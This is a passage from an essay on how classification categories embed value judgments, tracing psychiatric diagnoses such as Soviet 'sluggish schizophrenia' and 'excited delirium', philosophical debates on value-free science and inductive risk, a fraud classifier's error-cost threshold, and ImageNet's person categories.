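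Clive Boutilier, a Canadian who had entered the United States at 21, applied for citizenship in 1963 and disclosed an arrest. The government asked for his full sexual history, and its doctors certified him as a psychopathic personality based on his written statement. His own two psychiatrists agreed that he was gay but said this did not make him a psychopath. The Supreme Court upheld his deportation in *Boutilier v. Immigration & Naturalization Service* (1967). The majority held that the psychiatrists' opinion was irrelevant because Congress "was not laying down a clinical test, but an exclusionary standard". Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that such a label "may mean only an unpopular person".

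Under the ruling, a change in psychiatric opinion did not change the law. In August 1979 the Surgeon General told government doctors to stop certifying people for homosexuality alone. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum Opinion for the Acting Commissioner, Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1979) concluded that he had no power to redefine a term whose meaning Congress had set, and that immigration officers must keep excluding gay people without the doctors' help. Congress formally removed the bar in 1990 (*Health Based Exclusion Grounds in United States Immigration Policy*), seventeen years after the trustees' vote.

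### "Sluggish schizophrenia" in the Soviet Union

Soviet psychiatrists under Andrei Snezhnevsky in Moscow defined schizophrenia much more broadly than their Western colleagues, who were narrowing their definition in the 1960s and 1970s. The Soviet category of "sluggish schizophrenia" covered illness that advanced slowly, usually with only indirect signs and small personality changes. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* explains that this broad definition allowed psychiatrists to declare critics of the state legally incompetent.

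The diagnosis of sluggish schizophrenia depended on a value judgment about which changes of personality were signs of illness. A doctor could make the diagnosis without any symptom of psychosis, according to *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?*, so a dissident could not refute it by showing that he had no delusions. The same article describes electric shocks without anaesthetic, insulin comas and large doses of antipsychotic drugs. Van Voren, who has campaigned against political psychiatry for almost 45 years, calls it the main diagnosis used against dissidents in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021) and says that thousands were forced into hospital.

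Snezhnevsky probably did not invent the category for the secret police, according to *By any Other Name …*, a study of the Soviet concept published in German that compares his model with others in use in German-speaking countries at the time. *"Early Psychosis" as a mirror of biologist controversies* shows that research on mild schizophrenia began in Moscow as early as 1924, long before the campaign against dissidents. On this view, the institutions around the diagnosis mattered most. The state trained, appointed and dismissed psychiatrists, the courts were not independent, and a doctor who refused to cooperate with the police or the KGB risked losing his job or facing prosecution.

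This explanation is persuasive, but the definition was still harmful, because stricter criteria would have given an honest doctor more grounds for refusing. Soviet patients and doctors were in no position to object, so much of the pressure came from abroad, and by 1984 the Soviet psychiatric society was no longer a member of the World Psychiatric Association. The researchers kept their standing for longer. In 2021 the same association congratulated Anatoly Smulevich, one of the main researchers on sluggish schizophrenia, on his 90th birthday and thanked him for his contribution to psychiatry.

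### Schizophrenia among Black men at Ionia

The psychiatrist Jonathan Metzl studied a slower change at the Ionia State Hospital for the Criminally Insane in Michigan. *In Medical Records, a Story of the Racialization of Schizophrenia* (Metzl, 2010) describes how he and an assistant analysed the charts of nearly 600 randomly selected patients admitted between the late 1920s and the early 1970s. He also interviewed former staff but could not find any surviving patients. To protect identities, he merged real cases into composite histories, which readers cannot check against individual files, but he reproduced quotations word for word.

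In the earlier charts, patients with schizophrenia were often poor or lower-middle-class people from rural Michigan, many of them white women, whom the staff regarded as unfortunate. By the 1960s and 1970s, the hospital was discharging most of its patients but keeping men it considered dangerous, many of them from Detroit. Eight in ten of these men's charts had the word "Negro" on the front page, and the most common diagnosis by far was paranoid schizophrenia. *The Racial Foundations of American*, a review of Metzl's book in La Vie des idées, reports that across the whole hospital, the share of patients who were Black rose from about 15% to 40% by 1955, and that Black patients made up 60% of admissions at the end of the 1960s.

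Metzl emphasizes the wording of DSM-II, which described the attitude of a patient with paranoid schizophrenia as "frequently hostile and aggressive" and gave few practical criteria for telling one disorder from another. Hostility is a symptom only if the patient has no good reason for it, and at Ionia the people he was hostile to made that judgment. One ward note reads, "Paranoid against his doctors and the police."

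DSM-II's wording cannot have caused the early rise in the share of Black patients, because the manual appeared in 1968, thirteen years after that share had reached 40%. The review links the rise to riots in Michigan's prisons, after which officials sent dozens of prisoners to Ionia.

Metzl's later work also suggests that the association was older than the manual. In *The Protest Psychosis & the Future of Equity & Diversity Efforts in American Psychiatry*, Metzl (2023) describes searching leading journals with two colleagues. They found 1,468 general articles on schizophrenia and 737 that expressly described patients as Black, sampled both groups, and counted the words authors used most often for patients.

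| Period | Patients whose race the authors did not mention | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–1960 | withdrawn, apathetic, preoccupied, paranoid, shy | aggressive, fearful, depressed, withdrawn, disturbed |
| 1961–1970 | apathetic, depressed, withdrawn, uncooperative, unkempt | aggressive, criminal, depressed, hostile, paranoid |
| 1971–1980 | anxious, delusional, depressed, hallucinates, withdrawn | aggressive, angry, hostile, paranoid, destructive |

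"Aggressive" is on the list for Black patients in every period and never on the list for the other group. The counts measure how psychiatrists wrote about the two groups, not how the patients behaved. Researchers who recruited Black patients from prisons or locked wards would have seen more aggression there.

The evidence from Ionia has a similar limit. It was one hospital, for offenders, and its intake changed along with its diagnoses, so the charts alone can't show whether doctors were diagnosing differently or seeing different patients. Metzl writes that neither misdiagnosis nor racist doctors fully explain why these men stayed locked up. A purely local explanation is unlikely, though, because he cites a 2005 analysis of patient charts from elsewhere in which doctors diagnosed schizophrenia four times as often in Black patients as in white ones, with no sign that the Black patients were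 sicker. Some of the national difference may still reflect real illness, since poverty and city life are both associated with higher rates of schizophrenia.

Ionia's patients could contest the diagnosis only by appealing to the staff who held them. Some wrote every year to ask for release, and some charts contain thirty of these letters, with replies such as "Perhaps next year", followed by a death certificate. Psychiatrists dropped much of the disputed wording when they published DSM-III in 1980, and hospitals later trained staff to understand patients from other cultures, but the gap in diagnosis hardly changed. Metzl concludes that new wording and better attitudes were not enough while the institutions stayed the same.

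### "Excited delirium" as a cause of death

In 1985 Charles Wetli and David Fishbain described seven people who took cocaine, became agitated and paranoid, and died. None had a lethal amount of cocaine in the blood, and the autopsies found no anatomical cause of death. Wetli and Fishbain called the condition "excited delirium". Later authors widened the definition. According to *The role of restraint in fatal excited delirium*, the typical case became that of a man in his thirties with a history of drug use or mental illness who died while someone, usually a police officer, was restraining him.

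No test can confirm excited delirium, so a medical examiner diagnoses it by ruling out other causes. That inference is weak, because restraint can also kill without leaving a clear mark at autopsy. The diagnosis otherwise depended on descriptions of behaviour. HealthDay's *Doctors Group Pulls Paper on Excited Delirium* (2023) reports that a 2009 paper from the American College of Emergency Physicians listed unusual strength, tolerance of pain and bizarre behaviour among the symptoms. These criteria depended on the observer's judgment, and often only the officers holding the man down could say how strong he had seemed.

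*The Hennepin Healthcare Forced Ketamine Studies, Excited Delirium, and Police Violence* describes how Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, also promoted excited delirium as a diagnosis, and how emergency doctors cited its dangers to justify sedating people with ketamine against their will.

When a diagnosis is made after death, only others, such as relatives, lawyers and public inquiries, can dispute it. Even a diagnosis that an inquiry has rejected can remain in use. In 2011, after Canada's Braidwood inquiries had rejected excited delirium, a judge attributed Gordon Bowe's death to it and called the death accidental, though Calgary police had used a stun gun on him and restrained him. *'Excited Delirium', acute behavioural disturbance, death and diagnosis* describes Bowe's case and notes that medical reports on three men who died in custody in Warsaw between 2013 and 2017 also used the diagnosis.

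Doctors' organisations gradually abandoned the term "excited delirium". Scientific American's *Police Blame 'Excited Delirium' for Deaths in Custody* lists the American Medical Association and the APA among those that no longer recognised it, and the National Association of Medical Examiners rejected it as a cause of death in 2023. That October, the emergency physicians withdrew their paper after a campaign by some of their members. This left the term without support from any US medical association, according to Physicians for Human Rights' *Emergency Medicine Association Finally Withdraws its Approval of Policy Paper*. California had already become the first state to bar the term as a diagnosis or cause of death, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *A doctors group calls its 'excited delirium' paper outdated*.

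In *ACEP's Position on Hyperactive Delirium* (2023), the American College of Emergency Physicians tells members not to use the term "excited delirium" when they testify in court, but it still recognises "hyperactive delirium". A confused and agitated patient may need urgent treatment, and doctors need a name for that state even if people have misused another name to explain a death.

### Can anyone define disorder without values?

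Spitzer's test of distress or impairment removed one bad category, but it works less well in other cases. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* gives the example of a patient with schizophrenia who hears commands from God but is not distressed and functions well. Most psychiatrists would call him ill, but under Spitzer's test he is not. A definition that relies on suffering alone would count too many people as ill, since people also suffer from grief and exams.

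The philosopher Christopher Boorse tried to define disease by biological function alone, without value judgments. Jerome Wakefield answered in the early 1990s with a definition that combines a fact with a value, which *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* quotes in full. Under Wakefield's definition, a condition is a disorder if it causes harm "as judged by the standards of the person's culture" and results from an internal mechanism failing to perform its natural function, the effect for which evolution selected it. Being unable to read is a disorder if the relevant mechanism has failed, but not if the person was simply never taught.

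Wakefield's definition of disorder requires both dysfunction and harm. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* explains that if dysfunction alone were enough, doctors could call contented and capable people disordered for departing from a biological standard, and if harm alone were enough, they could classify any unpopular behaviour as an illness. The definition correctly excludes the Soviet dissidents, who angered the state but in whom no mechanism had failed. DSM-III contained a similar safeguard, quoted in *What is in a name?*, which required that "the disturbance is not only in the relationship between the individual and society".

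Homosexuality is a harder test of Wakefield's definition. One opponent of the 1973 decision told Time that male and female are "programmed to mate with the opposite sex", and someone who accepts that claim could call same-sex attraction a dysfunction in Wakefield's sense. Whether it was a disorder would then depend on harm, and homosexuality counted as harmful by the standards of American culture in 1952, so the definition might have kept it in the manual. A defender can reply that other people's hostility caused the harm, and that Wakefield requires the condition itself to cause it. That would be a fair reply in most such cases, but it relies on a moral judgment about who is responsible for the harm.

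The factual half is also difficult to apply, because scientists know little about how evolution shaped desire or belief. Culture may affect it too. *What are Mental Disorders?* discusses this possibility and the problem of deciding how much suffering is excessive, a judgment that varies by period and culture. The philosopher Bill Fulford's objection goes further. According to *Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder*, he argues that physical medicine also depends on values, which people overlook because nearly everyone agrees that a broken leg is bad. If he is right, a lack of disagreement about a category is poor evidence that it contains no value judgment. Wakefield's distinction is still useful because it requires anyone proposing a diagnosis to say what has gone wrong inside the person as well as what others dislike.

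### What people lose with a diagnosis

Zachar and Kendler point out that astronomers could have left Pluto's status undecided with few consequences, whereas psychiatrists have patients to treat and insurers who won't process a claim without a code. A diagnosis can also entitle someone to sick pay or protect them from dismissal. Opponents of the 1973 change made a similar argument when they warned that gay people would stop seeking treatment they needed.

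The value of access to treatment depends on the treatment. Drescher writes that the replacement diagnosis legitimized therapies meant to change people's sexual orientation, and presumably helped get insurers to pay for them. Spitzer had also wanted psychiatrists to help unhappy patients accept themselves, but psychiatrists could do that under a diagnosis such as depression.

A missed diagnosis can also harm people. Metzl reports that doctors overdiagnosed schizophrenia in Black patients while underdiagnosing depression and anxiety. A depressed man misdiagnosed with schizophrenia needed a doctor both to remove that diagnosis and to recognise his depression.

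In some cases it is better to keep a diagnosis and change the rules about what follows from it. The APA's civil rights statement acknowledged that many people with other psychiatric labels also lost their rights for irrational reasons. Dropping those diagnoses would have deprived them of treatment, but a legislature could stop employers or licensing boards from treating a diagnosis as proof of incompetence.

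Michigan's legislators passed laws that reclassified many of the "criminally insane" at Ionia as simply insane, and people who had been there for decades were released. Naomi Lutz, a former employee, told Metzl that some of them could not manage alone and walked back to ask for readmission, but the staff could not keep them.

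## Philosophical arguments: can a classifier's categories be free of values?

Psychiatrists who looked for a value-free definition of disorder faced one case of a general problem. Since at least the time of the sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, scholars have argued about whether researchers can study things like health or poverty without judging what is good. Their arguments can show that somebody has to make a value judgment at a particular step, but showing that an institution harmed anyone as a result requires records and audits.

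The dispute is about moral, political and similar values, not about a scientist's preference for theories that are simpler or explain more. Under the "value-free ideal", moral and political values may guide what scientists study and limit how they treat their research subjects, but may not help to justify a finding. An agency can therefore decide on political grounds to look for fraud without violating the ideal. It is harder to say whether the agency can then determine who committed fraud without making another value judgment.

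### Words that describe and judge at once

In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as courage and kindness "thick" because they describe and evaluate at the same time. "Good" and "right" are thin because they evaluate something without describing it in much detail. "Abusive" is thick because calling a message abusive both describes and condemns it. Hilary Putnam made thick concepts central to a 2002 book against the division between facts and values. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) summarises the argument as a claim that these concepts bind factual and normative statements so closely that science cannot get rid of value judgments.

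Categories such as "abusive" and "deserving" still depend on value judgments when they are defined by factual rules, because people use those judgments to choose the rules. Suppose an engineer defines abuse as the use of any word on a list of insults. The list would flag a victim who quotes the insults she received, and miss a threat in polite language. To improve the list, the engineer has to decide which messages it gets wrong, and that means judging which ones are abusive. Similarly, a housing authority can replace "deserving" with "five years on the waiting list and no evictions", which any clerk can check, but somebody chose those criteria because of a view about who deserves a home.

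The argument is strong about where a category comes from, but weaker about how a classifier uses it. Once people have labelled enough messages, a program can imitate their labels without anyone making a new judgment. Nearly everyone may also share the original judgment, as in Fulford's example of the broken leg.

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Anna Alexandrova extends the point about concepts to scientific findings. She calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. "Long commutes go with lower well-being" is mixed because a researcher has to decide what well-being is before measuring it. "People with irregular hours commit more fraud" is also mixed if the definition of fraud depends on a view about blame.

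The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could avoid such claims. He distinguished appraising, which endorses a standard, from estimating, which only reports how far something meets it. On his view, the agency from the earlier example could write, "If fraud means any overpayment, 8% of claimants committed fraud," which is true whatever the writer thinks fraud is.

Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose which "ifs" to investigate. Researchers could adopt the community's own definition, but people in one community disagree. They could study every definition, but there are too many, including well-being as a meditative state or as knowledge of God. They could leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials, but she rejects this too, because value questions keep coming up during the work and because researchers learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists,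 for example, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen what institutions do to orphans.

Her last reply is less convincing for a public agency than for a field of research. A software supplier has no comparable expertise in what counts as fraud, and legislators have the authority to define it. But she is right that the questions recur. An annotator will eventually open the file of a claimant who reported her earnings late because her employer paid her late, and the statute may not address her case.

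Alexandrova accepts mixed claims but asks researchers to state their value judgments and check whether a finding survives a change of definition. Some findings do not. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that a high income improved how people evaluated their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether money promotes well-being depends on which of these the word means. The agency's two definitions of fraud give the same result for 9,300 of its 10,000 claimants, so the choice of definition matters for the other 700.

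When a finding depends on the definition, Alexandrova wants researchers to consult everyone concerned, including the people they measure. Her example is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what a measure of national well-being should cover. The office included as many items as it could, from happiness to life expectancy. That compromise suits a national index better than a classifier, which has to label each claimant as fraudulent or not.

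### Inductive risk and the threshold

Even people who agree on what fraud means may disagree about how much evidence they need before they accuse someone. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want to be more certain that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

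Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, quotes Hempel's list of the four possible outcomes: a scientist may accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. Hempel concluded that nobody can write a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses without first deciding how good or bad each outcome is.

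For a classifier, this reasoning leads to a formula. Let p be the probability that a claimant deceived the agency. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a false accusation, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, a missed case of deceit. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the agency flags the claimant, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the less costly choice when

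(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. An agency that considers a false accusation four times as bad as a missed case should flag people above 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If it considers a missed case four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The table compares the two policies for three claimants, giving the lesser error a weight of 1.

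| Probability of deceit | False accusation four times as bad: cost of flagging / not flagging | Missed case four times as bad: cost of flagging / not flagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 / 0.1: do not flag | 0.9 / 0.4: do not flag |
| 0.5 | 2.0 / 0.5: do not flag | 0.5 / 2.0: flag |
| 0.9 | 0.4 / 0.9: flag | 0.1 / 3.6: flag |

Only the middle claimant's outcome differs between the two policies. The evidence is the same in both columns, so that outcome depends entirely on the agency's values.

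The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 30 of every 100 people with a score of 0.3 really did deceive the agency. It also assumes that an error is equally harmful whoever it affects. But a month without payments is worse for a claimant with no savings than for one with savings, and to account for this, an agency would need a higher threshold for the claimant without savings.

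Douglas argues that inductive risk enters much earlier than the final decision. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin that became central to US regulation. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. A pathologist read the slides again for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each reading produced a different tumour count. The seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted, and reported a "consensus" whenever four of them agreed. Maine relaxed its regulations after their reading.

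A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth cancer protects the public but may impose needless costs on industry, while one who calls them all harmless avoids those costs but may leave the public at risk. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because they could have recognised the higher doses from the visible liver damage. Values may not explain all the differences in diagnosis, since the 1990 panel also used newer categories. But the example shows that labels can be uncertain before anyone analyses them.

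Annotators have the same difficulty. Suppose 100 claimants have similar records, and a full investigation would find that 10 clearly deceived the agency, 70 clearly did not and 20 are doubtful. If annotators label the doubtful cases honest, a model will learn that people with such records have a 0.1 probability of deceit. If they label them deceitful, it will learn a probability of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, the agency will flag nobody in the group in the first case and all 100 in the second. The people who set the threshold may never know that the annotators had to choose how to label the doubtful cases.

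Inductive risk exists only where there is uncertainty, and Douglas accepts that the consequences of error hardly matter when an error is almost impossible. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the agency's two imaginary classifiers, which never make a mistake but still classify 700 people differently. Alexandrova likewise separates mixed claims from inductive risk, because a mixed claim would depend on values even if scientists stopped considering the consequences of error.

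### People who respond to their labels

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people differs from classifying things such as electrons, because people can react to how they are classified. They often learn how experts have classified them, and may then change how they behave or think of themselves. The experts observe the changed behaviour and revise their description, which people react to in turn. Hacking called this "looping", and one of his main examples was multiple personality disorder, whose symptoms changed as patients and therapists learned what to expect.

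People have strong reasons to react to institutional labels. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe how US school districts began to score teachers by the change in their pupils' test results. Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers narrowed their lessons to what the tests covered, which changed what a high score meant. Jacobs and Wallach quote an older remark that measurements "both reflect structure in the natural world, and impose structure upon it".

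A loop can make a category look better or worse than it is. If the invented agency flags people with irregular hours, some may hide small jobs because they fear another investigation. The agency would then find more deceit among them and conclude that it had been right. Others may turn down extra shifts, which would reduce overpayments and make the policy look successful even though the workers would be poorer.

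Records can also come to fit a label when nobody changes their behaviour. In the example, 1% of claimants in each group deceive the agency. If the agency investigates 20% of those with irregular hours but only 5% of those on fixed wages, it will check 800 people in the first group and find 8 deceivers, and check 300 in the second and find 3. People with irregular hours are 40% of claimants but 73% of the known deceivers, so a model trained on these records will assign higher risk to claimants with irregular hours. The agency can correct this by checking a random sample of claimants, but that would not correct a true loop, in which people's behaviour really has changed.

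Looping does not show that a category contains a value judgment. Few quantities are more neutral than height, yet Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Toma and colleagues in which users of dating websites overstated theirs, men more often and by more than women. Looping does undermine the assumption that the evidence for a label is independent of the label. Looping is also hard to prove in a particular case. If teachers change their lessons after their school adopts a new scoring system, they may have some other reason, so a researcher needs a comparison with schools that did not adopt it.

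### Testing whether a measure fits its construct

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns the construct into a number. They argue that many harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the two, and they borrow tests from the social sciences to detect such mismatches.

Teacher scores, where the construct is a teacher's effectiveness, illustrate the tests. One widely used system, sold by the software company SAS, models each pupil's test result as the district average plus the effects of the pupil's present and past teachers. It treats each teacher as average until there is evidence otherwise.

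A measure should first be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a system of this general kind. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. A measure also needs construct validity, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven parts.

| Test | Question | Applied to the scores for teachers |
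|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A rise from 6 to 96 in a year does not |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Pupils' test results leave out much of what a good teacher does |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Sarah Wysocki scored low despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
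| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up a different construct? | Teachers consistently scored lower in schools with more poor or non-white pupils |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the formula? | A sound score should predict, say, whether pupils go on with the subject |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? | Scores that swing this much could hardly show, say, that experience improves teaching |
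| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Districts dismissed teachers over low scores, and lessons narrowed |

Clifford and Wysocki appear in Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Their two striking cases can show that something is wrong but not how often, so the pattern across schools is better evidence. Jacobs and Wallach discuss that pattern as a consequence of using the scores, but it is equally relevant to what the scores measure. They acknowledge that better teachers may have avoided those schools, but think it far more likely that the scores reflect existing inequalities.

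Convergent validity can mislead if the comparison measure is poor. Two risk scores trained on arrest records will tend to agree, and both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

The last test in the table is the most disputable, because a critic could say that the consequences of using a measure have nothing to do with its accuracy. Jacobs and Wallach follow the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that the values reflected in those consequences also shape how people understand the construct. Their kitchen example supports a more modest version of this view. A designer may measure a wheelchair user's standing height perfectly and still put the worktop out of reach, because standing height is the wrong measurement for that decision.

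None of the tests can settle what the construct ought to be. Checking whether a score captures effective teaching requires some idea of what effective teaching is, and parents, principals and ministers may have different ideas. Jacobs and Wallach call such constructs "essentially contested". Some traditions refuse to measure a construct until everyone agrees on its meaning, but Jacobs and Wallach consider it enough to state which meaning a measure uses. They add that people who disagree about the meaning are debating values, and should do so explicitly rather than through competing formulas that the people affected can't follow.

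*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to question the use of language models to judge other systems' output. This matters for classifiers too, because language models now often annotate data.

The tests also work on whole populations, and a measure that is valid on average may be wrong for a particular person. For example, the time applicants have held their current job may predict loan repayment well for most people, but it counts against someone who has just changed jobs. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, propose to detect such mismatches by comparing the data used in a decision with the person's own description of their situation. They also point to the German form for care allowances, which rates independence in daily activities on a four-point scale and poorly captures conditions that come and go. To test the method, they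 built a collection of 30,000 synthetic self-descriptions based on German credit records from the 1970s, so the collection can help researchers develop the method but cannot show how often banks misdescribe real applicants.

### The defence of value-free findings

Betz begins his defence of the value-free ideal with an argument from democracy. Politicians rely on scientific findings, so if those findings contain moral assumptions, a handful of experts will partly decide a society's goals. The same worry applies to classifiers, and perhaps more strongly, because voters choose neither the software supplier nor the annotators.

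Betz accepts that Rudner and Douglas would be right if scientists had to give plain answers, such as "dioxins cause cancer" or "there is a safe dose". But scientists can hedge by giving a range, showing how the result changes under different assumptions, or reporting only that something is possible. He takes as his model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. If scientists know the full probability distribution of a quantity, they should report it. If they know only its order of magnitude, they should report that, and if they hardly understand a process, they should say so. Developers of a classifier would similarly report a probability for each claimant, with its margin of error, and leave the choice of threshold to someone with democratic authority.

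Rudner had anticipated a simple form of this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and must have decided that the evidence for this was strong enough. Douglas makes a similar point about estimates of uncertainty, which can also be wrong. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a statement until nobody can reasonably doubt it, so that "we do not know whether this is safe" can be as certain as "coal burns".

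Betz seems right that a sufficiently cautious statement can avoid a serious risk of error, but people may not be able to use it. Stephen John's *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* disputes Betz's main example, the IPCC, arguing that the panel still has to "translate" claims. Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments must make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. A classifier's developers have less room for caution than a climate panel, because even if they report "between 0.2 and 0.6" for a claimant, the benefits system may accept only one number.

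Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, defends the value-free ideal by arguing that anyone who lets moral and political values help justify hypotheses must also accept some bad research practices, such as bias in favour of whoever paid for the research. These practices are among the reasons many published results have failed when other researchers repeated the studies. A classifier supplier whose fee depends on the number of people it flags could, for example, defend a low threshold as concern for public money.

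Douglas can answer this because she allows values to determine how much evidence a decision needs, but never to count as evidence. For example, wanting a claimant to be guilty is not evidence that the claimant is. The distinction is clear in principle, but an outsider who sees a low threshold cannot tell whether it was set out of concern for taxpayers or for the supplier's fee.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that algorithms force people to be specific, and so make trade-offs between competing values visible. They say this depends on legal requirements that let outsiders examine the whole process.

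An outsider could use the threshold formula to work out the weighting of errors implied by an agency's threshold. If the agency flags everyone above a threshold t, it is acting as if a false accusation were t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed case. At 0.5, the two are equally bad. At 0.1, the agency is treating a missed deceiver as nine times as bad as a false accusation. A claimant's lawyer could ask a minister to defend that figure in public. An investigator who follows a hunch also weighs the two errors, but nobody can work out the ratio from the case file. The ratio is only a starting point for questions, because an agency may have set its threshold to produce as many cases as its staff can handle.

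### What remains after the threshold is public

These replies work well for thresholds. Developers can report probabilities, legislators can decide how much weight each kind of error gets, and anyone can check whether the agency applies those weights. The replies work much less well for the choice of construct, because even a perfectly accurate probability of overpayment, reported with its margin of error, is not a probability of deceit. Betz acknowledges that his argument does not address the criticism based on thick concepts.

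A log of the model's objective would help up to a point. If the invented agency had to record "target: any overpayment", a reader could see that this does not match the word "fraud" in the agency's letters. The car-loan team that Passi and Barocas observed kept renegotiating its target, and a log would at least have preserved each version. But a log shows only which target people chose. If it reads "target: confirmed fraud", the reader must still find out who confirmed the cases and by what definition. People can also agree that the agency chose overpayment and still disagree about whether it should have.

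Conditional wording has a similar limit. Nagel and Betz can both accept "if fraud means any overpayment, this claimant probably committed fraud", and an honest developer could put it in a report. But the agency cannot stop someone's payments conditionally. When it stops them, it adopts the definition, and the claimant's file usually contains the label without the "if".

Explanations of individual decisions don't address the construct either. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) examine explanations such as "the bank would have approved your loan if your income were $5,000 higher". These are easy to understand and may help an applicant plan, but Huang and Grote are pessimistic about how well such explanations help people challenge a decision, partly because they are a poor way to find errors in the data. The agency could likewise tell a claimant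 that regular hours would have kept her off the list. That may be true, but it takes the agency's meaning of "fraud" for granted. Huang and Grote treat the fit between construct and target as part of justifying the whole model, and they argue that its developers and the authorities that use it, not the person it classifies, must show that it is reliable.

A caseworker without a classifier also needs a definition of fraud, and may have a worse one that nobody has written down, so the difficulty of defining fraud is no argument for returning to unrecorded discretion. But a caseworker who reads that an overpaid claimant's employer paid her late can see that "fraud" is the wrong word and raise it with a supervisor. If a classifier trained on overpayments flags the same claimant, that counts as a correct prediction.

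## Reading category lists and interviewing the people who write them

A claimant who wants to dispute an agency's use of the word "fraud" first has to find out what the agency means by it. Category analysis does this from documents, often without access to the model. The analyst obtains the list of categories, traces each one to its source, and asks what it assumes is normal and what the list leaves out. At the invented benefits agency, the analyst would find that "fraud" comes from a column of overpayments in the accounts. The overpayment calculation assumes a steady monthly wage, and the list has no category for a claimant whose employer paid her late.

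The method also works on a model's inputs. A risk score may sort people only into high and low risk, but the facts it uses are also categorized, such as "married" or "speaks Dutch". Because a category list doesn't include actual cases, reading one can show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

### ImageNet's categories for people

The ImageNet pictures discussed earlier are a subset made for an annual competition, with only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full collection had about 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, and 2,832 of those were for people. *Excavating AI*, by Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen, examines these categories and the pictures in them.

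"Excavating AI" divides a set of training pictures into three layers: the taxonomy (the whole arrangement of classes), the individual class, and the individual labelled image. A small Japanese collection from 1998, with photographs of ten women making seven facial expressions, shows how the layers differ. Using its taxonomy means assuming that faces reveal emotions, and including a "neutral" class means assuming that a neutral face exists. Labelling a single photograph "angry" means assuming that the woman in it is angry, although she was acting in a laboratory.

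ImageNet's taxonomy put "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which was under "sensualist", so it classified a physical trait as a kind of sexual taste. Its classes included "failure", "debtor" and "kleptomaniac". It also had separate classes for assistant and associate professors, though a person's face doesn't show their academic rank. A photo of a woman asleep on a plane was labelled "snob", and one of a child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser".

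Most of these words came from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. A dictionary should include "loser" because people use the word, but ImageNet's builders used such entries to label photographs of real people. In 2009 they removed entries whose definitions contained a warning such as "offensive" or "derogatory", but many insults had no warning.

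The builders then searched the web for pictures of each remaining noun and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to click on the ones that matched. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) explains how categories with no visible meaning passed this check. People tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows something, and search engines return the most distinctive pictures. A search for "Bahamian" finds people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions, so the category came to show a stereotype of the nationality.

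Crawford and Paglen's project included a website, ImageNet Roulette, where the public could upload photographs to a model trained only on the person categories, to show what a model would learn from them. It returned insults to some visitors. Because the site was built as a demonstration, it is not evidence that an employer or police force ever used such a model. The pictures in the essay are also striking examples chosen from more than a million, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

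### What the clean-up removed

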